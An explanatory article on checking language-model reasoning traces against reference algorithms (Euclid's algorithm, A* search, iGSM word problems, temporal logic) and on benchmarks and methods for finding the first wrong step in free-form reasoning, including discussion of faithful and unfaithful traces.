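# Checking a language model's written reasoning against a reference algorithm

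## What it means to check written reasoning against an algorithm

When given a calculation or a puzzle, a large language model often writes out steps before it states an answer. Some of these problems can be solved with a known procedure that always works, as in long division, finding the shortest route through a maze, or running a computer program by hand. An ordinary program can carry out the procedure and compare the model's steps with the correct ones, line by line. This comparison shows whether the written steps are right, but it takes different evidence to determine whether the model's answer came from them.

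### How a model comes to write steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe this process with a function f that takes any string of tokens x and returns the next token, f(x). The system appends that token to the string, applies f to the longer string, and repeats. In their simplified setting, the token added in round T is the answer, and all T new tokens form the "chain of thought". Real models usually need more than one token for an answer, but they generate them by the same loop.

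Training produces the function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples, while an optimisation procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. They then refine the result, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

A trace is the set of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a scratchpad or a reasoning trace. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) firmly distinguishes a trace from an explanation that the model gives afterwards. OpenAI's o1 model hid its intermediate tokens and sometimes showed users a tidied summary, whereas DeepSeek's R1 displayed the tokens themselves. Someone who checked only o1's summary would not be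 checking its trace.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) has models write a trace of intermediate steps because a transformer that must answer at once cannot use more computation on a harder problem. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Writing more tokens gives the model more passes through the network, and it can store a partial result in the text and read it back later. For addition, the models were trained on the schoolbook working. The working for 29 + 57 is: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carry 0, so the total is 86. The training sums had up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models trained without the working failed completely, while models trained with it improved as their size increased. Written working also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from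 31.8% to 50.7%.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a sufficiently large model can write its own reasoning steps without special training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

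Developers now train for long traces directly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on the answer and the layout, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As Kambhampati and colleagues point out, this kind of training does not guarantee a correct trace. It reinforces whatever text tends to come before right answers.

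By contrast, there is a theoretical reason to expect training on complete, correct traces to be efficient. Hanneke and colleagues compare a learner that sees all T tokens of each example with a learner that sees only the last token. If the family of candidate functions is not too rich (technically, if it has finite VC dimension), the number of examples the first learner needs does not grow with T. The number the second learner needs can grow at almost any rate up to linear in T. Roughly speaking, this is because a full trace shows the learner T outputs of the next-token function instead of only the last one.

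### The reference algorithm and its states

To judge a trace one needs a standard. A reference algorithm is the procedure whose correct execution supplies it. Euclid's algorithm is a convenient example, because it is short and every step is simple arithmetic. It finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Write a mod b for the remainder when a is divided by b. The algorithm replaces the pair (a, b) with the pair (b, a mod b) and repeats until the second number is zero; the first number is then the answer. For 252 and 105 the correct run is:

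- 252 mod 105 = 42
- 105 mod 42 = 21
- 42 mod 21 = 0

The answer is 21. The state of an algorithm at a given step is the information needed to carry out the remaining steps. Here the state is the current pair, so the run passes through the states (252, 105), (105, 42), (42, 21) and (21, 0). For a computer program, the state would be the values of its variables, and for a puzzle with disks on pegs, it would be the position of every disk.

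*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-step procedure in general as a chain of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, which starts from an input x and stops as soon as a test on the input and the current state succeeds. Euclid's algorithm applies the same rule at each step and stops when the second number is zero. The number of steps depends on the input, so a trace can stop too early or too late as well as contain a wrong remainder.

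A checker is a program that reads a trace step by step and tests each step against the reference algorithm or the rules of the problem. A trace is valid if it passes every test of a stated checker. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, define validity for logical arguments in a way that also works well here. They split each step into a selection (the statements it draws on) and an inference (the statement it adds). A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the problem or an earlier inference, and valid if, in addition, every inference follows from its selection. A step can therefore fail because it selects an unsupported statement or because its inference doesn't follow.

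### A wrong line and a right answer

Suppose a model, asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, writes the following four lines and then answers 21.

| Line | What the model writes | Correct remainder for the numbers in that line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 mod 105 = 63 | 42 |
| 2 | 105 mod 63 = 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 63 mod 42 = 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 42 mod 21 = 0 | 0 |

Answer correctness depends only on the final answer, and 21 is right. The trace is still invalid because line 1 is false. Line 1 is the first wrong step, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. The arithmetic in lines 2 to 4 is correct for the numbers carried over from earlier lines. Lines 2 and 3 contain a propagated error, since they start from the mistaken 63 and do not belong in the correct run, but the model made no new mistake in them.

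The answer is still correct because 63 is the distance from 252 to 315, the next multiple of 105, and replacing 252 with its distance from any multiple of 105 doesn't change the divisors it shares with 105. Most other errors in line 1 would change the answer. A remainder on division by 105 must lie between 0 and 104, so line 1 has 104 possible wrong values, and only three of them (21, 63 and 84) lead to 21 if the later arithmetic is correct. If the model had written 40, correct arithmetic from there would have given remainders of 25, 15, 10, 5 and 0, and the answer 5. Checking only the answer would therefore catch most errors in this line but miss a few. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports such misses in practice, with invalid traces accompanying 31.6% of the models' correct answers on the hardest problems.

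A reasoning trace is valid only relative to a particular checker. A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 might factor the numbers instead of using Euclid's algorithm, writing 252 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 7 and 105 = 3 × 5 × 7, and then multiply the shared factors 3 and 7 to get 21. Every line is true, but a checker that expects Euclid's remainders would reject the trace. A checker can also be too lenient. The one that Puduppully and colleagues use tests which quantities each step draws on and whether the arithmetic is right, but not which operation combines the quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer. A validity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the checker tests.

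### Whether the model used the steps

A faithful trace reports the computation that produced the answer. The text of the faulty Euclid trace does not show whether it is faithful. The network may have miscalculated the first remainder as 63, worked out each later line from the numbers already written, and taken its answer from the last remainder above zero. The trace would then be an accurate record of a flawed calculation. Or the network may have produced 21 directly from the question, having seen this pair of numbers in its training data. The four lines would then have had no influence on the answer, and the trace would be unfaithful. The correct trace, with remainders 42, 21 and 0, could also be faithful or unfaithful.

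Both are possible because of the way the model generates text. At every round the function f receives the whole string, which includes the question as well as the trace, and nothing forces it to rely on the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw this as two routes from the prompt P to the answer A, one running through the chain of thought C (P → C → A) and the other a direct shortcut (P → A). They ask three things of a faithful trace:

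- Sufficiency: someone who has the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the trace, so that disturbing the trace changes the answer.

The Euclid trace is sufficient, since anyone can read the answer off its last lines, but this does not show that the model got its answer from them. Jia and colleagues note that necessity is causal, so studying transcripts cannot establish it. Testing for it requires changing the trace and checking whether the model's answer changes.

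Nwadike and colleagues propose such a test. If the model depends on a step, changing that step should change the output in a predictable way. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention. With an algorithm, the prediction can be exact. If we replace the 42 in the first line of the correct trace with 40 and let the model continue, a model that works from the written numbers should end at 5. An answer of 21 is harder to interpret, because a model would get 21 if it recomputed the false line or never used it. Replacing 42 with 63 would not test whether the model uses the altered number, because the answer is 21 either way.

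Sometimes the text does contain evidence of computation that the model did not write down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate what they call silent error correction with a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12. The trace gives the third side as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to get the perimeter. Taken literally, the written steps lead to 33, but the model answers 30. The 13 appears in neither the problem nor any earlier step, so the trace is not connected, in Creswell and Shanahan's terms, and the number must have come from unwritten computation. In the Euclid trace, the steps after the false 63 do lead to 21, so that trace offers no comparable evidence.

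Researchers use the word "faithful" in different ways. In their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) find that it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. Other researchers use it to mean accuracy about the model's internal process. Creswell and Shanahan combine the two ideas and call a system faithful if its underlying computation mirrors the rules of valid inference. Barez and colleagues list soundness, causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness as conditions for faithfulness, but they concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. That seems right, and it is a good reason to leave correctness out of the definition altogether. An engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer needs an accurate record of the mistake, and a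 definition that required correct steps would exclude that record.

### Why researchers use algorithms

Algorithms suit this work because a program can compute every correct state. A checker can find the exact line where a trace departs from the rules, without anyone judging whether the line looks reasonable, and can compute in advance what an edited step should lead to. Researchers can also generate unlimited new problems, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. They can also control problem length, which lets them test a model trained on short problems on longer ones. These longer problems are out of distribution, meaning that they differ in length or kind from the training problems.

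Checking written reasoning against an algorithm works only for a narrow range of tasks, because most of what people ask language models to reason about has no reference algorithm. The models in the most tightly controlled experiments are also small. Puduppully and colleagues trained networks of 124 million parameters on artificial word problems, and they call direct extrapolation to frontier systems unwarranted.

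Ordinary prose is harder to check, first because it is unclear what counts as a step. Evaluators often split a trace at each sentence or blank line, but Lee and Hockenmaier observe that a trace's format depends heavily on the data used to tune the model, so one step may contain a single subtraction and another a large part of an argument. It is also unclear how much a writer may leave out. The survey cites the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators marked as a necessary step in one dataset and an unnecessary one in another. Models may also abandon an attempt and start again. In one trace that Guo and colleagues print, the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts to re-evaluate the problem from the beginning. A checker needs a rule for whether an error in an abandoned attempt counts against the trace.

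When no mechanical test is available, evaluators have people or other language models grade the steps against a written rubric. Nwadike and colleagues accept this as a practical substitute, but want authors to state its limits and treat the grades as weaker evidence than a check by a program.

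## How a trace checker works

A checker for Euclid's algorithm takes only a few lines of code, and checkers for much harder problems follow the same plan. The programmer first chooses a format for the trace, such as one line reading "a mod b = r" for each division. The program parses each line into three whole numbers. It also stores a pair of numbers, which starts as the pair in the question, (252, 105). For each line, it tests whether a and b match the stored pair and whether r is the right remainder, then replaces the stored pair with (b, r). After the last line, it tests whether the second number of the stored pair is zero and whether the model's answer equals the first. When a test fails, the program can either stop or record the line and continue.

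A small model trained from scratch picks up the format of its training traces. With a large model, researchers can ask for a format in the prompt, or let the model write prose and translate it afterwards. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that translates the prose into a formal language and then tests its structure, constraints, individual steps and conclusion. If any test fails, the model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to a set number of rounds. After the last round, the system returns the model's newest answer without checking it. Because the translation is part of the checker, a mistranslated step can look like a reasoning error or hide one.

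### What counts as a correct step

The simplest standard is an exact match with one reference run. *TempoBench* (2025) applies it to automata, which are abstract machines that move between numbered states as they read inputs. One sample prompt describes an automaton with 8 states and 16 transitions, and the model must write out the exact sequence of transitions and states. Exact match suits this task because each input determines the next state, so there is only one correct run. Most computer programs also have only one correct run for a given input. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), three researchers read failed traces of program runs and marked the statement where each trace first departed from the program's real behaviour.

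A checker can instead test each step from the state the model wrote. The two standards give different results for the faulty Euclid trace, which begins with 252 mod 105 = 63. Under exact match, all four lines fail. Line 1 gives 63 instead of 42. Lines 2 and 3 compute 105 mod 63 and 63 mod 42, but the correct run computes 105 mod 42 and 42 mod 21. The correct run has only three lines, so line 4 has nothing to match. When each step is tested from the written state, only line 1 fails, because the later lines are correct for the numbers they start from.

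In the code, the two methods differ only in whether the program stores the correct 42 or the written 63 after line 1. Either way, the first wrong step is line 1. But the share of correct steps in this trace is 0% by exact match and 75% when each step is judged from the written state.

A looser standard is legality, which requires only that the rules of the problem permit each step. In a puzzle with disks on pegs, every permitted move passes, including one that leads away from the solution. For greatest common divisors, the rule could be that each new pair must have the same common divisors as the old one. A checker that read only the pairs would accept the move from (252, 105) to (105, 63), and therefore the whole faulty trace. It would also accept a trace that used repeated subtraction instead of division, which exact match would reject.

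### Comparing steps with everything the premises imply

A checker can also ignore the order of the steps and compare each one with everything that follows from the problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in TRACE, a system for testing how well models reason about time (*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*). Every event in TRACE is an interval with a start and an end. Thirteen relations, such as "before", "meets" and "overlaps", cover every way two intervals can be positioned relative to each other. The system generates a consistent set of events, gives some of their relations as facts, and asks a yes-or-no question about an unstated relation that the facts determine.

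The prompt tells the model to list its steps in a structured format, each with two events and a relation between them. A parser extracts the steps. For each pair of events, a solver computes every relation consistent with all the facts. A step is valid only if it states exactly that set of relations.

Suppose A overlaps B and B overlaps C, where "overlaps" means that the first interval starts earlier and ends partway through the second. A might then end before C starts, end just as C starts ("meets"), or overlap C. The step "A before C" fails because it leaves out two possible relations, and the model has to write "before, meets or overlaps". If A is also before D and D is before C, then A must be before C. The three-way step now fails, although it still follows from the two facts about B. A checker that tested each step only against the statements used to derive it would accept the three-way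 step.

TRACE is also lenient in one way, since it does not ask where a step came from. A trace that only repeats facts from the question passes, and so does a trace whose single line is the conclusion. This affects how to read the results. Zhou and colleagues sort outputs into four classes:

- True reasoning: the answer is right and every step is valid.
- Spurious guessing: the answer is right but at least one step is invalid.
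- Answer misalignment: every step is valid but the answer is wrong.
- Complete failure: the answer is wrong and at least one step is invalid.

On 1,200 questions, spurious guesses made up 28.0% of the outputs of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 7.8% of the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 itself. The gap is large enough to be informative, but the test does not fully justify the class names. A model that repeats a few facts and then guesses correctly between yes and no would be classed as truly reasoning. This is plausible, because Zhou and colleagues found long traces that only rephrased or reordered the given facts. Conversely, an otherwise sound derivation is classed as a "spurious guess" if it contains a single invalid line, even one the model never needed.

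The format also caused problems. Zhou and colleagues classify steps such as "Cs less_than Gs" as hallucinations, because Cs is not one of the events and "less_than" is not one of the 13 relations. But their prompt uses the letter s to mark the start of an interval, so this step compares two starting times and may well be true, even though it breaks the format. On the hardest questions, DeepSeek-R1 reached its length limit in 74 of 200 cases, and these parsing failures are weak evidence about whether its steps were correct. The models also write the structured list after a longer stretch of thinking, which TRACE doesn't check.

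### A checker for maze searches

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. The mazes are 30 by 30 grids in which each cell is either free or a wall. A path moves up, down, left or right from the start to the goal. For every cell it reaches, A* records g, the number of moves from the start, and h, an estimate of the number of moves left. Here, h is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The sum, f = g + h, estimates the length of a path through that cell.

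A* also keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. In each round, it moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, the search ends and A* reconstructs the path. Otherwise, it adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list, or lowers their g if it has found a shorter way to reach them. With this choice of h, the path it returns is always a shortest one.

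The trace records each addition to the open list as "create x y cA cB" and each move to the closed list as "close x y cA cB". Here x and y are the cell's coordinates, A is its g and B is its h. Take a corridor of three cells, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), with the start at (1,0) and the goal at (2,0). A correct run is:

1. create 1 0 c0 c1
2. close 1 0 c0 c1
3. create 0 0 c1 c2
4. create 2 0 c1 c0
5. close 2 0 c1 c0

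The checker replays these operations on open and closed lists of its own. The same team later published the work in a journal, as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*. The appendix that Stechly and colleagues added for that version names seven types of error:

- Parsing error: part of the text is not a well-formed create or close operation.
- Wall exploration: the trace explores a wall cell.
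- Invalid neighbour: a create operation names a cell that is not next to the cell closed last.
- Already closed: a close operation names a cell that is already on the closed list.
- Not in open list: a close operation names a cell that is not on the open list.
- Goal not reached: the trace ends without closing the goal.
- Trace-plan mismatch: the trace breaks no rule of the search, but the path that the model gives as its answer does not agree with it.

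The checker reports only the first error in a trace, because one invalid operation can invalidate many later ones. If a model illegally creates a cell, for example, every later operation on that cell is also invalid. Parsing errors are an exception, because the program first tests whether the whole trace parses. If any part does not, it records a parsing error and stops. A trace with an illegal operation near the beginning and one that does not parse near the end therefore counts as a parsing error. Parsing errors were the most common type among models trained on correct traces, so for many of their invalid traces the published figures do not show where the search first went wrong.

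The corridor also shows that a checker can miss an error if its list of tests is incomplete. Inserting "close 0 0 c1 c2" between lines 4 and 5 makes the search explore the dead end before the goal. At that point (0,0) has an f of 3 and (2,0) has an f of 1, so A* must close (2,0) first. But the altered trace passes all seven tests. It parses, stays off the walls, and creates only neighbours of the cell closed last. Both cells are on the open list when the trace closes them, the goal is closed by the end, and the answer, one move to the right, agrees with the trace.

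The 2025 preprint listed a test that would have caught this. It treated a close operation as invalid if another open cell had a lower f. The journal version's seven error types don't include that test. For the model trained on one common type of maze, those seven types account for 57.4% of traces and error-free traces for the remaining 42.6%, so no traces are left for a separate category of priority errors. Unless the program counts priority errors under another name, the same trace is invalid by the preprint's list and valid by the journal's.

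Without the priority test, the checker would also accept other kinds of search written in the same format, such as a depth-first search, which follows one passage to its end before trying another, or a search that skips some of a cell's neighbours. None of the seven descriptions mentions recomputing g and h, so wrong costs might pass too. A trace that passes is a legal search of the maze, but it may not be a run of A*, the algorithm the model was trained on. This doesn't weaken the finding that many traces are invalid, since a stricter checker could only have rejected more of them.

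### A checker for word problems

iGSM is a generator of artificial grade-school word problems. It records how every quantity in a problem depends on the others, and Puduppully and colleagues use these records to check traces. In one of their examples, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. The problem also gives a number of walruses in an estuary, which is irrelevant. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder on division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The reference trace runs as follows:

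| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| w, ilea in each manatee | 18 |
| A, manatees in each salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q, salivary glands in each manatee | A = 21 |
| m, organs in each manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| z, organs in each salt marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The checker runs four tests. Every name used in a calculation must be defined earlier. Each definition must use exactly the quantities listed for it in the dependency records. The arithmetic must be right modulo 23, so 21 × 16 = 15 would fail. The last quantity defined must be the one in the question.

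Replacing Q + w with A + w would fail the dependency test, even though A and Q are both 21 and the result is still 16, because the checker compares which quantities a step uses, not their values. This usually makes sense, because a model that uses the wrong quantity may get the right number by luck. In this example, though, Q = A is a premise of the problem, so A + w follows by substitution. A checker that compared steps with everything the premises imply would accept it. At the hardest level, 377 correct answers came with a trace in which a step used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or its result had the same value as the right one. Puduppully and colleagues do not separate lucky matches from legitimate substitutions, so the true number of reasoning errors is probably somewhat lower than the number of invalid traces.

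As Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge, the checker ignores which operation a step uses, so it would accept m = Q × w. That step reads the right quantities, and 21 × 18 = 10 is correct modulo 23. The next line would then give 21 × 10 = 3, and the trace would pass with an answer of 3 instead of 14.

One of their models made this kind of mistake when counting the bones in an anteater enclosure. The enclosure had 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none, and 1 lizard with 8, for a total of 20. The model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile, and got 22 modulo 23. It read only quantities it should have read, and every equation was true. Among problems with 15 operations, all 20 valid traces with wrong answers had this fault.

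A checker that tests only arithmetic misses many wrong traces. Hegde (2026) found in *Detection Is Not Enough* that two thirds of wrong traces contained no false equation, because the model had carried out a mistaken plan correctly. A detector that compared each trace only with itself flagged these traces less often than correct ones. To catch such errors, a checker needs some record of what the problem requires, such as the iGSM checker's dependency records.

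### Local, propagated and restored errors

A checker is more useful if it separates original mistakes from their consequences. *Faith and Fate* (2023) does this by drawing a calculation as a graph, in which each intermediate value is a node and its parents are the values used directly to compute it. The paper compares the graph of the model's written calculation with the correct graph and distinguishes three types of error. A node has a local error if its parents are right but the computation is wrong. It has a propagation error if the computation is right but at least one parent is wrong. It has a restoration error if its value is right although the computation is wrong.

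The faulty Euclid trace gets these labels if line 1 is compared with the first line of the correct run, line 2 with the second, and so on:

| Step | Written value | Value in the correct run | Computation right for the written numbers? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 63 | 42 | No | Local error |
| Line 2 | 42 | 21 | Yes | Propagation error |
| Line 3 | 21 | 0 | Yes | Propagation error |
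| Line 4 | 0 | None | Yes | No counterpart |
| Answer | 21 | 21 | Yes | Propagation error, with the right value |

Line 4 is hard to classify because the mistake made the run longer. The graph for a multiplication has the same shape whatever the digits are, but the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm depends on the values. The answer is also hard to classify. Its value is right, but it isn't a restoration error because the model correctly took the last nonzero remainder. The three error definitions also don't cover a node whose parents, computation and value are all wrong.

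A true restoration error would occur if line 2 read "105 mod 63 = 21". The equation is false, but 21 is the second remainder in the correct run, so the trace would match that run again. The model may have noticed the problem and repaired it, as the name suggests. The right-triangle example, where a hypotenuse written as 16 later became 13, is such a case. The model may also have made a second mistake that happened to give the right number.

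A calculation with an error is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when there are few possible values. In iGSM there are only 23, and multiplying by zero removes any error in the other factor. This is how, at the hardest level, 119 of the 377 correct answers came out right despite a step that used the wrong quantities. The product of a four-digit and a two-digit number has five or six digits, so a chance match is much less likely. Yet *Faith and Fate* reports that 82.3% of the correct answers to such multiplications came with at least one error in the written calculation. The paper treats this as a sign of memorisation. Since the model had not trained on multiplications of that size, computation that it did not write down may explain the result equally well.

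### Order, omissions, rounding and backtracking

Many problems can be solved correctly with the steps in more than one order. When two open cells share the lowest f, A* may close either one, and an exact-match checker would reject a correct run that broke the tie differently from the reference. The priority test in the 2025 preprint avoided this by rejecting a close operation only if another open cell had a lower f. The iGSM checker accepts any order in which each quantity comes after the ones it depends on.

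Models also skip or merge steps. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, a model might go straight from (252, 105) to (42, 21), leaving out (105, 42). A checker can handle this by running the algorithm forward from the last accepted state and looking for the state the model wrote. Whoever designs the checker has to decide how many steps ahead it may look. If there is no limit, a model could jump from the question to the final state in one line, and the checker would be testing only the answer. A limit of one step would make it reject any correct trace that skips a step.

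Rounding can make a step right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose a model divides 200 by 3, writes 66.67, multiplies by 3 and writes 200. The last value is right in the exact calculation, but 66.67 × 3 is 200.01, so the step is wrong given the written state. If the model writes 200.01 instead, the verdicts are reversed. A checker can allow a small difference, but rounding errors can grow over a long calculation, and a margin wide enough to cover them may also let real mistakes through. Tasks that use only whole numbers avoid the problem. In iGSM, for example, every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22.

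Backtracking is easy to check when it is part of the algorithm. An A* trace can explore a dead end and then close a cell elsewhere in the maze, because that cell is still on the open list. Backtracking is harder to check when a model corrects itself in the text. Suppose the model writes 252 mod 105 = 63, then "wait, that should be 42", and finishes correctly. A checker that stops at the first failure would mark the trace invalid at line 1. Another checker could save the state before each line, restore it when the model withdraws a step, and mark the trace valid based on the steps that remain. The iGSM checker takes the stricter approach. It counts redefining a quantity as an error, so a model that corrected itself by defining the same quantity again would fail.

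The reference can be wrong too. Stechly and colleagues found errors in under 1% of the A* traces from an earlier project. They then wrote their own implementation of A* to make sure all their training traces were correct.

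## Finding the first wrong step in free-form reasoning

Most traces are ordinary prose, which a program can't parse as easily as lines in a fixed format. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a $50 jacket by 20% and then raises it by 20%. Asked for the final price, a model writes:

1. The rise cancels out the cut.
2. So the jacket still costs $50.
3. To check: 20% off $50 leaves $40, and 20% on top of $40 makes $48.

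Before checking this, someone has to decide whether lines 1 and 2 are one step or two, and what "cancels out" means. The mistake is in line 1, but a reader who misses it will notice a problem only at line 3, where the arithmetic is right. Checking prose therefore requires dividing the text into steps, interpreting them, and tracing a problem back to the step that caused it.

### A benchmark with human labels

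Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts find the first wrong step by hand. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Because some solutions came in many short fragments and others in a few long paragraphs, the researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language model divide the text into complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped those whose final answer had changed.

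Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The annotators did not label later steps, because it is debatable whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct.

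One problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The correct answer is 152. The model correctly subtracts a full turn to get cos 208°. Its first wrong step is to use cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to get cos(−28°). The next step correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, so it contains only a propagated error.

Experts often disagreed about where a solution went wrong. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. The labels are therefore more dependable than one expert's opinion, but many of the hardest cases are missing.

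The labels also show that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### How ProcessBench scores a detector

For each solution, a detector either names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Let C be the share of error-free solutions that it passes, and E the share of faulty solutions for which it names exactly the right step. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

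F1 = 2CE / (C + E)

F1 is the harmonic mean of C, the share of correct solutions that a detector passes, and E, the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. If C is 0.9 and E is 0.5, F1 is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, whereas the ordinary average is 0.70. The harmonic mean penalises a detector that does well on only one kind of solution. For example, a detector that passes everything has C = 1 and E = 0, so its F1 is 0. Naming step 4 when the first error is in step 3 counts the same as missing the error altogether.

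F1 does not account for where errors tend to occur. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 faulty runs by AI agents working on scientific tasks and found that 68.1% of first errors came at the very first step. A program that always named that step would be right 68.1% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. This is partly due to the test's design, since an agent's first action was usually a tool call. Errors in ProcessBench also cluster in the early steps, so it would help to report the score of the best fixed guess beside each detector's.

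In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1, at 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Zheng and colleagues prompted both of these general models to criticise each solution. They also tested process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. One of these, Math-Shepherd, scored 31.5. Its training labels were estimates of how likely each step was to lead to a correct final answer, which is a poor guide when so many correct answers follow a wrong step. A reward model that the researchers trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

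Step labels still matter for finding the first wrong step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each step a probability of being valid and takes the first step below 0.5 as the error. It outperformed an ordinary reward model trained in the same setup by 9.2%, but a model trained with much more step-level supervision did best overall. A reward model trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1.

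### Where an error starts and where it shows

A common way to locate an error is to go through the steps in order and stop at the first one that does not seem to follow. As in the jacket example, this can blame a later step for an earlier mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, address this with a method called PRO, short for Progression-aware Reasoning Origin. It needs no training, since a language model makes all the judgements in response to prompts:

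1. For each step, the model judges whether the step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and whether it is a sound basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the model splits that step and the next one into smaller pieces and judges them again.
3. The first failure that remains becomes a suspect. The model reads the whole trace and proposes other suspects, up to five in all.
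4. The model rewrites each suspect step and judges whether the rewritten version fits its surroundings. It then uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

In the jacket example, line 1 might pass the first test, but line 3 would still give the model a reason to return to line 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second test can only move the point of detection earlier or leave it unchanged. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the second test only adds places where the method can stop. The proof does not show that an ideal checker would need the second test, since a perfect version of the first test would, by definition, always find the first wrong step. PRO is useful because language models sometimes accept steps they should reject.

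The researchers compared PRO with GoV, an earlier method that checks steps in order. They used the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and a set of 450 medical traces, half of which contained a deliberately inserted error. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the results were:

| Test | Method | Error-free traces passed | First errors located exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GoV | 97.4% | 71.0% | 82.1 |
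| GSM8K | PRO | 90.7% | 76.8% | 83.2 |
| Medical | GoV | 80.4% | 28.9% | 42.5 |
| Medical | PRO | 72.4% | 38.2% | 50.0 |

PRO located more errors in both tests but also raised more false alarms. The net gain on GSM8K was small, with PRO's F1 ranging from 0.2 points below GoV's to 1.1 points above it across the four judge models. PRO's advantage was larger on the medical traces and on long chains in an artificial arithmetic task, where PRO scored 56.5 and GoV scored 46.6.

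Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing suspects. With a smaller judge model on GSM8K, the full method had an F1 of 79.1. Removing the final comparison lowered F1 to 57.8, and removing the second test and the splitting as well raised it to 68.6.

One medical trace concerns a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 give plausible facts about the immune system, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urine output. GoV flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, which matches the label. But the unsupported claim in step 2 does not lead to the furosemide error in step 5. Step 5 looks like a separate mistake, so the example is better evidence that PRO can find the earlier of two errors than that it can trace an error to its source.

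### Models looking for their own mistakes

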